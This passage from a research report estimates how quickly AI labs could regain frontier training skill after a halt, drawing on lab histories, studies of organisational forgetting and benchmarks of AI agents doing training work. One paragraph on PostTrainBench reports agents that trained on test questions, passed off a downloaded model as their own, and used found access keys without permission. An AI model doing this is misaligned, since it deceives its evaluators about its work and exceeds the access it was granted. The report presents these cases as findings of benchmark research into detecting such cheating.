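After that, Magic improved efficiency through tens of changes to the design, the optimizer, the training objective and the data. No single change has to be large, because thirty changes that each raise efficiency by 8% together raise it tenfold. Magic found, as others have, that many ideas that help tiny models do nothing for big ones. It also found that it could harmlessly remove some features that most language models share, which a team that copied a published design would not discover.

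By September 2026, Magic had matched the base model of DeepSeek-V4-Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. A run ten times larger, at about $4 million, did better than every open base model Magic tested. These comparisons measure how well a model predicts new text, mainly code, research papers and mathematics. Magic deliberately gave less weight to local news, sport and facts about well-known people, so the saving would be smaller for a general-purpose model. The company has also not yet shown that its post-training is as good. But if its methods became public, a later rebuild would need far less computation for pretraining, and both the rebuild time and R₀ would shrink.

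### Few chips, and plenty of money

Moonshot never stopped training, so its history offers little evidence about rebuilding, but it is a good test of whether a chip shortage holds back a follower. Kan and colleagues wrote on 9 July 2026 that Chinese laboratories had too little computation to truly reach the frontier. One week later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranks third in the world, three points behind the leader. Magic estimates that K3's training methods were 2.5 times as efficient as those of Kimi K2, a year older. The ranking may overstate K3's ability, since CAISI's unpublished tests showed a much longer lag for DeepSeek than public benchmarks did.

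Microsoft is the best example of a rich company that did not catch up. It had data centres and access to OpenAI's intellectual property, which Kan and colleagues say it failed to use effectively. Its laboratory pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 8,192 chips in about three weeks, a modest run for a company of its size. In July 2026, Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* compared the company's coding model with GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two of its rivals' smaller and cheaper models.

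Microsoft may not have been trying to lead. It could sell OpenAI's models, and it presents its own mainly as a way to cut costs, often by 50–90%. Still, for years it had legal access to much of what other followers had to guess, and that access did not lead to a frontier model of its own. Another company's documents and code seem to be of little use without a team committed to using them.

| Laboratory | People | Computation | Time | Result |
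|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025–26 | New leaders, with researchers hired from OpenAI and others | Kept its large clusters | 9 months to Muse Spark, 15 to Muse Wonder | Fourth on a general index, then a lead in agent tasks |
| xAI, 2026 | Lost all 11 co-founders, hired from Cursor | Kept more than 200,000 chips | Under 5 months | Two points behind the leader |
| Reka, 2023–24 | Small team, several from large laboratories | Rented clusters of hundreds to thousands of chips | Under a year | Matched GPT-3.5 |
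| Magic, 2024–26 | Start-up that had trained only small models | Largest run about $4 million | Nearly 2 years | Base model ahead of open rivals |
| Moonshot, 2025–26 | Trained models continuously | Far fewer chips than US leaders | A year from Kimi K2 to K3 | Third on a general index |
| Microsoft, to 2026 | Own laboratory, with access to OpenAI's technology | 8,192 chips for its main run | Not a single project | Competes with rivals' smaller models |

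### What slowed the slow ones

Problems with chips held back Reka and Magic, but they don't explain the difficulties with Llama 4 or at Microsoft. Magic is the clearest case of missing skill, since nearly two years passed there between the first failed attempts and the published result. But its engineers spent only part of that time learning to train stably, and the rest improving their methods beyond anything published.

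At the large companies, poor management did at least as much damage as missing skill. Llama 4's researchers needed someone to choose between their plans. The Next Web blamed the departures from xAI on the organisation, since money and machines were plentiful. Hiring didn't solve the problem at Meta. The company recruited three people from OpenAI's computing team in April 2026, and Kan and colleagues report that one had quit by July over the culture of the infrastructure group.

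Data is the most likely reason for Muse Spark's weakness in coding. Reinforcement learning needs tasks that the model can attempt and software or instructions for checking the result. A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, so its maker has to test it on the model many times. Laboratories pay more than $5,000 for a decent coding task. One supplier, Mechanize, pays software engineers over $400,000 a year and expects one good task a week from each. Anthropic bought more coding data than anyone else, and its own engineers had been writing tasks for over a year.

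Meta responded in May 2026 by assigning about 3,000 engineers to this work. If each produced one task a week, the output would be worth at least $15 million a week at the price laboratories pay. According to Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, Meta also asked thousands of engineers to use its in-house coding agent every day, so that their work could improve its models. A company that had to halt could store such tasks and reuse them later, so this cause of delay would matter less for it than it did for Meta.

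### A fixed target and a moving one

Muse Spark was late partly because its competitors kept improving. Meta had planned to release the model, code-named Avocado, in mid-March 2026. The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado* reports that the model beat Google's Gemini 2.5 in internal tests but fell short of Gemini 3.0. Meta postponed the release, and its leaders discussed licensing Gemini for a time. Gemini 2.5 had been one of the strongest models when Meta's rebuild began, so if every other laboratory had stopped in mid-2025, Meta would have been back at or near the frontier within nine months.

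A laboratory that starts behind takes longer to catch up if the frontier keeps moving. If it starts g months behind and makes v months' worth of frontier progress every month, it reaches a fixed frontier after g/v months and a moving one after g/(v − 1). A laboratory that is a year behind and works at twice the leaders' pace needs 6 months to reach a fixed frontier and 12 to reach a moving one. If it is only a quarter faster than the leaders, it needs about 10 months for a fixed frontier and 48 for a moving one. At the leaders' pace, it reaches the fixed frontier in a year but never catches the moving one.

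xAI was much faster than the leaders for a short time. In July 2026, Grok 4.5 was six points behind the best model on the Intelligence Index. Five weeks later Grok 4.6 had gained five points while the best score had risen by one, so the gap was two. (These figures all use the August version of the index, which gave the same models about two more points than the July version.) Had the frontier stood still, the gap would have been one.

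After a general halt, the level to regain would be fixed, so rebuilding would take less time than a follower needs to catch a leader that is still advancing. Microsoft's failure to catch up also makes rebuilding look slower than it would be, because a company can fall short of the current frontier and still be well past last year's.

In a recorded discussion of GPT-4.5 in April 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked his staff how many people it would take to retrain GPT-4, then two years old, from scratch. Fedotkin (2025), in *OpenAI engineers*, reports that they estimated 5 to 10, although hundreds had worked on the original. Hugging Face's estimate for Llama 3 was similarly small, at two or three people.

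Training at a new scale took much more effort. In the same discussion, quoted in Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with exactly the same software as GPT-4. No single cluster was large enough, so the engineers had to spread the training over several, and they had to bring many pieces of work together in a short time.

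The estimate of 5 to 10 people is too optimistic as a guide to a halt. It assumed people who had kept training larger models for two years and could use everything they had learned and built in that time. A halt would stop work at the newest models, which laboratories would have only just learned to train and whose training they would have had the least time to automate. A better question for OpenAI's engineers would have been how many people could retrain GPT-4.5 after two years without a large run.

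### Hiring when every laboratory has been idle

Almost all the companies that started late or started again hired people who had recently done the same work elsewhere. Hyung Won Chung's career shows how far know-how can travel this way. Tay names Chung among the people whose code he admired at Google. Chung later worked at OpenAI, and Kan and colleagues list him among Meta's recruits. He could take his judgment about what was worth building to each new job, though not the code.

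Recruits can also keep a company from repeating other people's failures, because they remember unpublished ones. Meta may have been paying partly for this. Nobody has separated the effect of its recruits from the effects of its chips, data and nine months of practice, and the regression on developers could not separate them either.

Hiring moves know-how between companies without adding to the total. While some laboratories are still training models, a company that has lost its skilled people can hire others with recent experience. Suppose six companies each need 50 people who have recently worked on large training runs, and there are 300 such people in the world. If one company loses all 50 of its people, it can hire replacements from the other five, leaving them short of staff. If a long halt drives half of the 300 into other careers for good, the six companies cannot all be fully staffed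 in the short run, however much they pay.

Three of the six could still have full teams. A single project run by a government, or by one company that outbid the rest, could hire whichever of the 150 it wanted. The first laboratory to return to the old frontier might therefore lose little time to departures, even if the industry took years to recover. Such hiring helps less if people stay but forget, because everyone the project could hire would be out of practice.

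A halt would also hurt outside suppliers. Reka rented its clusters from companies that ran them year-round. Several firms that sell tasks for reinforcement learning now each take in more than a billion dollars a year. Experts on the platform of one such firm, Mercor, logged over 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 4,800 people working full time. These firms would lose their main customers in a halt, and they and their experts might no longer be available when a laboratory resumed work.

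In other ways, a laboratory that reopened would be better off than these entrants. If it had kept its files, it would have proven code, a large dataset and an old model that it knew how to make and could compare new ones with. Reka and Magic started without any of these, and Meta chose to replace much of what it had. xAI comes closest to the position of a reopened laboratory, but its remaining engineers never stopped working, and Meta's first recruits came almost directly from laboratories that were training new models.

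## What other industries forget when production stops

None of the AI companies that started again had been idle beforehand, so their histories can't show how fast know-how fades without practice. Economists have studied this in shipyards, aircraft plants and ambulance services, where output rose and fell or staff changed often. They call the loss organisational forgetting, even when it happens because the people with the know-how left.

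Estimates of how fast organisations lose experience range from 25% a month to zero. At 25% a month, an organisation would have about 3% of its experience left after a year.

### The forgetting model

Most of these studies rest on two equations. The first keeps count of experience. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, takes it from work that Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple published in 1990:

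E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1)

E(t) is the organisation's experience in month t, counted in units of output such as ships, and q(t−1) is the number of units it finished the month before. δ is the retention rate, the share of experience kept from one month to the next. If δ is 1, no experience is lost and E(t) is total past output.

The second equation turns experience into cost:

C = A × E^(−b)

C is the cost of one unit, usually measured in hours of labour, A is the cost when experience equals 1, and b sets how steeply the cost falls as experience grows. Each doubling of experience multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). Aircraft engineers have long used a "20% learning curve", on which each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, so 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

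When production stops, q is zero and experience shrinks to δ^t of its old level after t months. Suppose a yard has the experience of 100 ships and retains 94% of it each month. After an idle year it has the experience of 48 ships. On a 20% curve, where each doubling of experience cuts cost by 20%, its next ship costs only 27% more than its last. Losing exactly half the experience would undo one doubling and raise cost by 25%, since 1/0.8 is 1.25, and the yard has lost slightly more than half.

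If output is steady, experience stops growing when each month's loss equals each month's gain. That happens at q/(1 − δ), where q is monthly output and δ is the share of experience retained each month. A company that retains 96% a month therefore never has more than 25 months' worth of experience, however long it has been in business. A team that trains a model every quarter ends up with four times the experience of one that trains a model every year, whatever the retention rate. If each doubling of experience cuts labour by 20%, the quarterly team needs 36% less labour per model, which fits Hugging Face's view that frequent practice helps.

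Forgetting is also hard to detect when production is steady. Benkard notes that data from a smooth production run could fit a 20% learning curve with no forgetting as well as a 25% curve with 5% forgetting. Only swings in output can distinguish the two. Frontier training has mostly grown, so even a developer's complete internal records might not be enough to estimate how quickly it loses know-how.

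### Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American shipyards built many Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a standard design. The time to build a ship fell to about an eighth as the yards gained experience, according to the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*. Argote, Beckman and Epple concluded that the yards also forgot quickly. The essay quotes a book by César Hidalgo that puts their estimate of the loss at 15–25% a month.

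Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better records from the US National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting than earlier estimates, rates that "may well be zero". The records allowed him to control for the mix of ships each yard was building. When a yard switches to a more complicated ship, it needs more hours per ship, and the extra hours look like forgetting in a model that doesn't account for the switch.

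Hidalgo gives Thompson's estimate as a loss of 3–6% a month, which is hard to reconcile with "may well be zero" unless the estimate is very uncertain. A yard would lose half its experience in about 11 months at 6%, and in almost two years at 3%.

The learning side of the model is also uncertain. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) found that the estimated rate of learning depends on whether one counts the yards' investment in equipment, and that part of the yards' productivity gains came at the expense of quality. AI developers' records would pose the same problem, since yearly improvements in a laboratory's models may come largely from learning or mostly from buying more chips.

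### The Lockheed TriStar

Lockheed built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984, and its output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. Benkard obtained the labour hours for each of the first 238. The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours per plane started to rise, although an ordinary learning curve never rises.

A learning curve without forgetting leaves about 45% of the variation in labour unexplained, and adding a retention rate reduces that to 9%. Benkard's preferred estimate is that Lockheed retained 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. He also finds that each doubling of experience cut labour by 35–40%, compared with the traditional figure of 20%. On his figures, a year without production would have raised the labour per plane by about 36%.

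Lockheed introduced a version with a shorter fuselage in 1978. Only about 70% of the experience with one version carried over to the other, so the first plane of the new type took roughly 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. This complicates the case for forgetting, because the new version arrived around the time labour was rising anyway. Benkard also tried an equation with no forgetting and a fixed penalty for building two versions at once, and it fitted almost as well. He rejects it because labour began to rise too early for that explanation, and because the new version became less efficient for about two years after its introduction.

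He thinks Lockheed's high workforce turnover made the forgetting worse. Under the union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs as they opened up, and during layoffs they could take the jobs of junior colleagues. A single vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, and the company had to retrain people each time.

*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) summarises a different explanation by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analysed the costs of the MD-80 airliner at McDonnell Douglas, so they knew what happened on a production line when output changed. Parts ran short, workers went on strike, and airlines with grounded planes sometimes asked the factory to take replacement parts from unfinished planes. A model that included these disruptions but no forgetting closely matched the MD-80's costs. The three economists had no data on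 parts shortages for the TriStar, so they used a substitute measure and found that forgetting played a much smaller role than Benkard had concluded.

They also found that costs at both companies rose slightly around strikes and soon returned to normal. The small rise is consistent with Benkard's estimates, which imply that a three-month stoppage raises labour per plane by up to 8%, but the quick recovery is not. In his model, experience returns only through new production, and closing half the gap takes 17 months at a steady rate of output. The strikers apparently relearned their jobs faster than they had first learned them. But supervisors and managers had kept the line going during the strikes, whereas a halt in AI training would leave the supervisors out of practice too.

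### Ambulance crews

Experience can fade because people leave or because those who stay get rusty, and records of whole companies can't show which is happening. To separate these causes, David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records that identify the paramedic on each of about 613,000 ambulance runs to accidents and assaults in Mississippi between 1991 and 2005. They measured performance by the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. The nearest free ambulance takes the call, so experienced crews can't choose the easy cases.

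An ambulance company retained about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next. This is equivalent to losing 11% a month, and leaves about 25% after a year. When David and Brachet tracked people individually, they found that each quarter the company retained 77% of the experience of paramedics who stayed, but only 37% of the experience of those who had left. They attribute about 62% of the forgetting to turnover and 38% to individuals' skills fading.

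If these rates held in an AI laboratory, keeping all the staff would raise the share of experience left after a year from 24% to 35%, so most of it would still be lost.

However, the loss did little harm to the ambulance service. A paramedic with 50% more experience was only about 40 seconds faster. The estimates for individual paramedics imply that losing three-quarters of one's experience adds about 5%, or just under two minutes, to a run. Fast forgetting matters much less when experience makes little difference to performance, so the retention rate alone can't show how much damage a break would do.

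David and Brachet also tested whether related work helps maintain a skill. Paramedics treat both injuries and medical emergencies such as strokes, but practice with medical cases had no clear effect on their speed with injured patients.

### Architects and programmers

Building ships and airliners is very different from training models, which a fairly small number of specialists do at computers. Boone, Ganeshan and Hicks (2008) studied more similar work in *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services*, using seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm. The firm became more efficient with experience, and learned faster as its experience grew. Its knowledge showed virtually no depreciation.

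This is the most encouraging result for anyone planning a halt. A design project from several years ago can be as useful as a recent one to people who are still designing. But the result comes from a single firm that kept taking on projects throughout, so nobody there had to start again after two years away.

Software development is closer still to training neural networks. Kang and Hahn (2009), in *Learning and Forgetting Curves in Software Development*, examined 556 projects at a large Korean IT company. They compared each project's labour cost with how often, and how recently, its team members had worked in the same business field, with the same technology and with the same development method. Doubling the team's experience lowered the cost by about 15% for the business field, 29% for the technology and 26% for the method.

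Only knowledge of methods clearly faded, by 1.9% per unit of time. The unit is far more likely to be months than the days Kang and Hahn report, because at 1.9% a day, a year's break would make a project about 21 times as expensive. At 1.9% a month, the same break would leave a team with 79% of its experience with a method and raise labour costs by about 11%. Knowledge of technology may have faded too, as it did in one of their alternative equations.

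"Methods" here means knowing how to organise and carry out a project, including how to manage its scope, timing and risk. In AI, the closest equivalent is knowing how to prepare and supervise a large training run. Knowing a programming language or a type of chip counts as knowledge of technology. The company had the highest rating in a widely used scheme for assessing how well software firms define their processes. Its knowledge of methods faded anyway, so written procedures apparently don't remove the need for practice.

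### How fast individuals lose a skill

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 1,344 results from 457 reports, provides the largest body of evidence on individuals. People who stopped using a skill lost half of their training gains after about 6.5 months if the test measured accuracy, 13 months if it measured speed, and 11 months if it measured both. If the decline follows the same kind of curve as organisational forgetting, these figures correspond to losses of about 10%, 5% and 6% a month.

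In model training, a loss of accuracy can do more harm than a loss of speed. An engineer who takes twice as long to read a loss curve delays the project by some hours, but one who misreads it may let a bad run continue for weeks.

All the skills in the meta-analysis had a physical component, and model training has almost none. Kang and Hahn cite an experiment in which people forgot mental tasks more readily than manual ones, so these figures might understate how fast skills in model training fade. But many of the people in such experiments had only just learned the skill, while an engineer at a frontier laboratory may have used theirs for years.

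Krüger, Wiemann and colleagues (2019) compared what developers said they remembered of their own code with a standard forgetting curve. The curve matched only for files that a developer had edited once. It did not match when the developer had edited a file repeatedly or colleagues had changed it. The engineers who maintain a laboratory's training software edit the same files repeatedly, so a curve for material seen once is probably a poor guide to how fast they forget.

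In a laboratory study of individual learning, *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, Bailey (1989) found no relation between how fast people learned a task and how fast they forgot it. So an AI lab that picked up a technique quickly, as several latecomers did, won't necessarily lose it quickly. Bailey's subjects were also poor judges of their own memory. A company that wanted to know how much it had lost would therefore do better to have its engineers train a model than to ask them.

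### What a year's break would cost

The table applies each estimate to a complete stop. The last column uses the same 20% curve throughout so that the rows are comparable.

| Source of the estimate | Loss per month | Experience left after 12 months | After 24 months | Extra cost per unit after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, early estimate (high) | 25% | 3% | 0.1% | 204% |
| Liberty ships, early estimate (low) | 15% | 14% | 2% | 87% |
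| Ambulance companies | 11% | 24% | 6% | 59% |
| Liberty ships, later estimate (high) | 6% | 48% | 23% | 27% |
| Lockheed TriStar | 4% | 61% | 38% | 17% |
| Liberty ships, later estimate (low) | 3% | 69% | 48% | 12% |
| Software methods, if time is in months | 2% | 79% | 63% | 8% |
| Architectural engineering | about 0% | about 100% | about 100% | about 0% |

Unit costs vary much less than the amount of experience left after a year. Under the low early estimate for Liberty ships, less than a quarter as much experience remains as in the TriStar row, but the cost of a unit is only 60% higher.

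The effect of forgetting depends as much on the slope of the learning curve as on the retention rate. On Benkard's steeper curve, losing half the accumulated experience raises the cost by about 55% instead of 25%. On the paramedics' curve, the same loss raises the time per run by less than 3%. Nobody has published this slope for frontier training runs.

Every row is also an extrapolation to a complete stop. The shipyards, ambulance companies and design firm kept producing throughout, and even Lockheed finished at least four planes in its slowest year. Their retention rates measure how much less old production counts than recent production while work continues. In a complete stop, the last people who remember how to do a job may leave before they can train anyone else.

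### The closest match for model training

Benkard noticed that the industries with documented forgetting used a lot of labour, had high turnover, and relied on individual workers for most of their learning. He contrasts them with chemical plants and semiconductor factories, where engineers improve the process by continually making small adjustments. Those adjustments can stay in place after the engineers who made them leave.

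In this respect, training a frontier model is more like running a chemical plant than assembling an airliner. Chips account for a large part of the cost. Much of what engineers learn ends up in code and settings, which an idle period wouldn't erase. A company with enough money could pay most of the specialists involved to stay.

The main reason to expect faster forgetting is that large runs are rare. Benkard thinks low output partly explains Lockheed's high rate of forgetting, because workers rarely repeated some tasks and could spend four weeks on a single assembly. A frontier training run takes weeks or months, and a company may do only a few a year. If a laboratory did two large runs a year and retained experience at Lockheed's rate, its experience would level off at about four runs' worth.

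Hardware also changes faster in AI than it did at Lockheed. If 70% of experience carries over to an airliner with a shorter fuselage, the share that carries over to a new generation of chips may well be lower. Part of this loss is obsolescence, which would happen even if work never stopped.

Turnover could be higher or lower at AI laboratories than in manufacturing. AI laboratories have no union rule that moves ten people for each vacancy, but a company that stopped training would probably reassign its engineers to products or other research, which would have a similar effect. Benkard suggests that a manufacturer might do better to keep underused workers, or to arrange in advance to rehire those it lays off. Both ideas would suit an AI laboratory because its salaries are small compared with the cost of idle chips.

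How much skill small training runs would preserve during a halt depends on how closely they resemble large ones. Lockheed's 70% suggests that practice on a very similar task preserves a good deal of skill, while the ambulance records suggest that practice on a less similar one may preserve little. A run on a thousand chips is probably very similar to a run on 16,000, because it uses the same software and fails in most of the same ways. An experiment on eight chips is less similar, at least for the people who keep large clusters running.

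The evidence suggests that a laboratory that keeps most of its staff loses perhaps 2–6% of its experience a month. The lower figure comes from the Korean software teams and the higher one from the upper end of the later shipyard estimates. This range is a judgment based on analogies and could be too high or too low. At these rates, the laboratory would have between half and four-fifths of its experience left after a year, and on a 20% learning curve its next model would take 8–27% more work.

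The loss would be much worse if many people left. Suppose half the laboratory's experience leaves at the start, along with the people who have it, and the laboratory then loses 4% of what remains each month. After a year it has 31% left, and the next model takes about 46% more work. That increase is in the engineers' work, not the computation, so it needn't delay the model by the same percentage.

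### When one missing skill stops the job

A smooth curve suits airliners because building each plane involves thousands of separate tasks. If a worker has forgotten how to fit one part, the plane takes a few more hours to build but still works. Benkard tried a version of his model in which workers learned something from some repetitions of a task and nothing from others, and the results hardly changed. He thinks this variation averages out over so many tasks.

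In model training, a single mistake can spoil the whole product, as the duplicated random seed did in SmolLM3. A learning curve wouldn't show a detail like that, or like the film of fat in Collins's sapphire experiments.

Suppose a large run needs 20 separate skills, each known by two people, and everyone has an independent 30% chance of leaving for good during a halt. If the laboratory loses 30% of its experience along with 30% of its people, the next model would cost about 12% more, on a curve where cost falls 20% with each doubling of experience. But the chance that both people with a given skill leave is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, so the chance that all 20 skills survive is 0.91²⁰, or about 15%. The laboratory would probably lose at least one skill, and the run would have to wait until it hired someone who had that skill or worked it out again.

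If several skills are missing, different people can recover them at the same time, so the delay depends mainly on the skill that takes longest. Even losing ten skills hardly matters if each can be relearned in a week. But a missing skill that goes unnoticed until full scale could delay the team by months, because they may first have to run a large job and see it fail.

The published estimates can't include any project that never resumed because a crucial person had left. Their data cover only ships that yards launched, planes that Lockheed finished and patients who reached hospital, so the estimates probably understate the worst outcomes.

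This kind of loss is also easier to prevent than gradual forgetting. In the same example, if five people had each skill instead of two and the same share of staff left, the chance of keeping all 20 skills would rise from 15% to 95%. A laboratory with several months' notice of a halt could get much of this benefit by having engineers work beside colleagues on tasks that only one or two people have done.

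## Tests of AI agents that do training work

A laboratory facing a halt could also preserve some of its skills by using AI agents, which are models that write code, run it and act on the results with little supervision. A stored agent keeps its abilities, while engineers may change jobs or get out of practice. Whether an agent could replace engineers who have left depends on how much training work it can do and where its knowledge comes from.

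### Reproducing a method from a description

In a competition called the NanoGPT speedrun, people try to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Each record comes with its complete training script and a description of what changed. By May 2025 contestants had cut the time from 45 minutes to less than three.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turns this history into 19 tasks that test how much a written description conveys. In each task, an agent gets the script behind one record and tries to match the speed of the next. It gets either no hints or one or more of three: an outline of the new code, a plain-language explanation, and a short paper about the change. A model drafted the hints, and the researchers checked and corrected them.

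The score is the share of the human improvement that the agent recovers:

share recovered = (t₁ − a) / (t₁ − t₂)

Here t₁ is the old record time, t₂ is the new record time and a is the agent's time. If the old record is ten minutes, the new one is eight and the agent takes nine, the agent has recovered half of the improvement.

Zhao and colleagues tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each agent wrote several versions of the script, ran them, and then either improved the best one or repaired a broken one. The agents struggled to match the human records with every kind of hint, including detailed ones. The hints described changes that were known to work, so the agents' difficulty was in turning a correct description into fast code.

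How much a description conveys depends on its reader, though, and these models date from early 2025 or before. An engineer who had trained many models might have needed only the outline. A laboratory's good notes may not be enough for a weak agent or a novice.

Agents do worse when they have to find the improvements themselves. On a related test, NanoGPT-Bench, coding agents including Codex and Claude Code recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made over several months, according to a summary on the site backlist. The agents mostly adjusted existing settings.

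### Who made the speedrun faster

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, analysed the same speedrun in April 2026. By then 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut training time 31-fold, to 1.43 minutes. METR's researcher classified every record with help from Claude Code. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted techniques made it a further 3 times faster, and contestants' own inventions a further 1.6 times. On a logarithmic scale, about 86% of the progress came from copying or adapting other people's work. One contestant gained 30% mostly by switching to a newly released feature of PyTorch.

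This is encouraging for a rebuild, because published techniques would survive a halt. But the speedrun began with an old design, so its first contestants could improve it using years of published research. One of the first 20 records depended on a new invention, compared with a third of the later records.

Four of the records are credited to an AI agent and a person. The agents sped up low-level code, improved how the chips shared the work, and changed the learning rate and the length of the training texts. METR judged none of the four ideas deep, but noted that recent human records looked similar. One agent, Station, also found that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months, which no one had noticed because training still worked. SmolLM3's duplicated random seeds were a similar fault, so agents may be useful for finding mistakes that produce no error message.

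The records don't show how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents. The ideas may also have been in the agents' training data. A method that works at 124 million parameters may not help a frontier model, although Moonshot later used Muon, an optimizer from this competition, for Kimi K2.

### Post-training with internet access

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much more freedom. An agent gets a base model with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, one H100 chip and internet access, but no starting code or data. It has ten hours to raise the model's score on one of seven tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

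Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026, raised the base models' average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. The official versions, which the models' developers had post-trained, averaged 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap between the base models and the official versions. It closed 89% of the gap on a test of calling software functions, but only 9% in creative writing.

Even this overstates what the training achieved. The base models scored 18.1% without any training when the researchers put a few worked examples in the prompt. The examples alone therefore gave about two-thirds of the best agent's gain, probably because much of that gain came from answering in the right format.

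Agents improved quickly, however. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored only 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, had scored 17.1%. In a few cases an agent beat the official model. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. Google's version had to be good at many things, though, while the agent had to improve only one score.

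A common objection to such results is that agents with internet access may be finding recipes instead of inventing them. In one such case, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Gemma-3-4B to write Python. It searched the web for a public collection of coding exercises by name, so it already knew what to look for. It then started training on 203,178 examples, which would have taken almost 15 hours when the budget was ten. After nearly six hours, the training timed out. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and later settled on 30,000, and the model's score rose from zero to 37.3%. An experienced engineer would probably have checked the expected duration in the first few minutes.

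The objection matters less for a rebuild than for judging whether agents can advance the field, because a rebuild only needs the old methods to work again, whoever thought of them. But a halt mainly threatens unpublished know-how, which an agent can't look up.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting a downloaded finished model as their own, or using access keys they had found to generate training data without permission. Rank and colleagues used another model to look for cheating, and gave offending runs the untrained model's score. A laboratory that relied on agents would need people who can tell real gains from false ones, a skill that small-scale experiments also require.

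### Training without the internet

By November 2026 agents could do much more, even without looking anything up. *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cut off their internet access and compared their work with recipes and software that experts had built. Three of the six tasks involve training. In one, the agent trains a model from scratch; in another, it improves a base model before a fixed stage of reinforcement learning ("mid-training"); in the third, it builds a reinforcement learning system that teaches a model to fix software. Each allows 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 chips. The other tasks involve running finished models and building software for agents.

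The index in the last column of the table averages all six tasks, with the human-built solution set to 1. Claude Code and Codex are the programs the models use to read files and run commands.

| Agent | Pretraining (perplexity, lower is better) | Mid-training (accuracy) | Reinforcement learning (tasks solved) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code | 12.77 | 31.9% | 53.3% | 1.25 |
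| GPT-6.1 Sol with Codex | 13.33 | 17.8% | 53.0% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 12.89 | 20.1% | 51.7% | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with Codex | 17.58 | 15.5% | 44.2% | 0.70 |
| Kimi K3 with Claude Code | 13.60 | 5.1% | 42.2% | 0.60 |
| Human-built solution | 14.17 | 17.5% | 53.9% | 1.00 |

Opus 5.5 beat the human-built solution on five tasks and matched it on reinforcement learning. Using Opus 5.5 for the three training tasks cost about $150, not counting the chips.

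In pretraining, Opus 5.5 first measured how fast the chips could train, then chose a model small enough to train on plenty of text in the time available. It started its main run after 44 minutes. It used the Muon optimizer, while the human recipe used AdamW, and it lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 40% of the run, compared with the last 1.3% in the human recipe. Opus 5.5 produced a better model than the human recipe did, with about half as much computation.

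The comparison somewhat favors the agent. Ai2's developers designed the human recipe for their OLMo 2 model, not for a 12-hour run on four chips. A good engineer with the same 12 hours would probably have changed some of the same settings. Beating the published recipe, as Opus 5.5 did, is therefore easier than beating the people who wrote it.

Reinforcement learning shows more clearly what weak agents lack. Several agents collected thousands of practice attempts but hardly changed the model. In some runs, the updates were lost to rounding. The bfloat16 format has no number between 1 and about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1 leaves it at 1. In others, the software restored an old learning rate whenever it reloaded its saved state, or the agent failed to export the parameters it had trained. Such mistakes don't necessarily stop a run, and an engineer who has made one before knows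 to check for it. The three strongest agents avoided them without help and raised the share of tasks the model solved by 13 to 15 percentage points. Of the eight agents built on open-weight models, seven made no improvement that Zhou and colleagues could distinguish from noise, and one made the model worse.

Agents also differ in how well they divide up work. Zhou and colleagues repeated one of the other tasks, in which agents build software to run a large model, but required each agent to delegate to at least five helpers. Opus 5.5 gave its helpers chips to test their work on, and its score rose from 7.31 to 10.32. GPT-6.1 Sol kept all chip work for itself and handed out small repairs, and its score fell from 9.70 to 2.09. A laboratory that replaced a team with agents would still need to know who should do what, the kind of knowledge that Collins attributed to the group.

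Working on an existing system may be harder than building a small one from scratch. In *InfraDev* (2026), six agents had two and a half hours and a machine with eight chips to write changes to AI infrastructure. The best agent, GPT-6 Sol, completed 38.9% of all tasks. On the training tasks, the agents' success rates ranged from 26.3% to 52.6%. A laboratory that reopened would have to adapt a lot of old code to new chips, so these results may be a better guide to its first months than how quickly Opus 5.5 started from scratch.

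None of these tests shows whether agents can keep a large cluster running. At Llama 3's failure rate of one per 51,000 chip-hours, four chips have about a 0.1% chance of a failure in 12 hours. An agent running 16,384 chips would face a failure about every three hours.

### One researcher and a large model

The start-up Mirendil reported a much larger effort in October 2026. It said that one researcher, directing AI agents, had trained a coding model with between 100 billion and 500 billion parameters in three and a half months. The report's title, in translation, is "Large-scale pretraining without a pretraining team".

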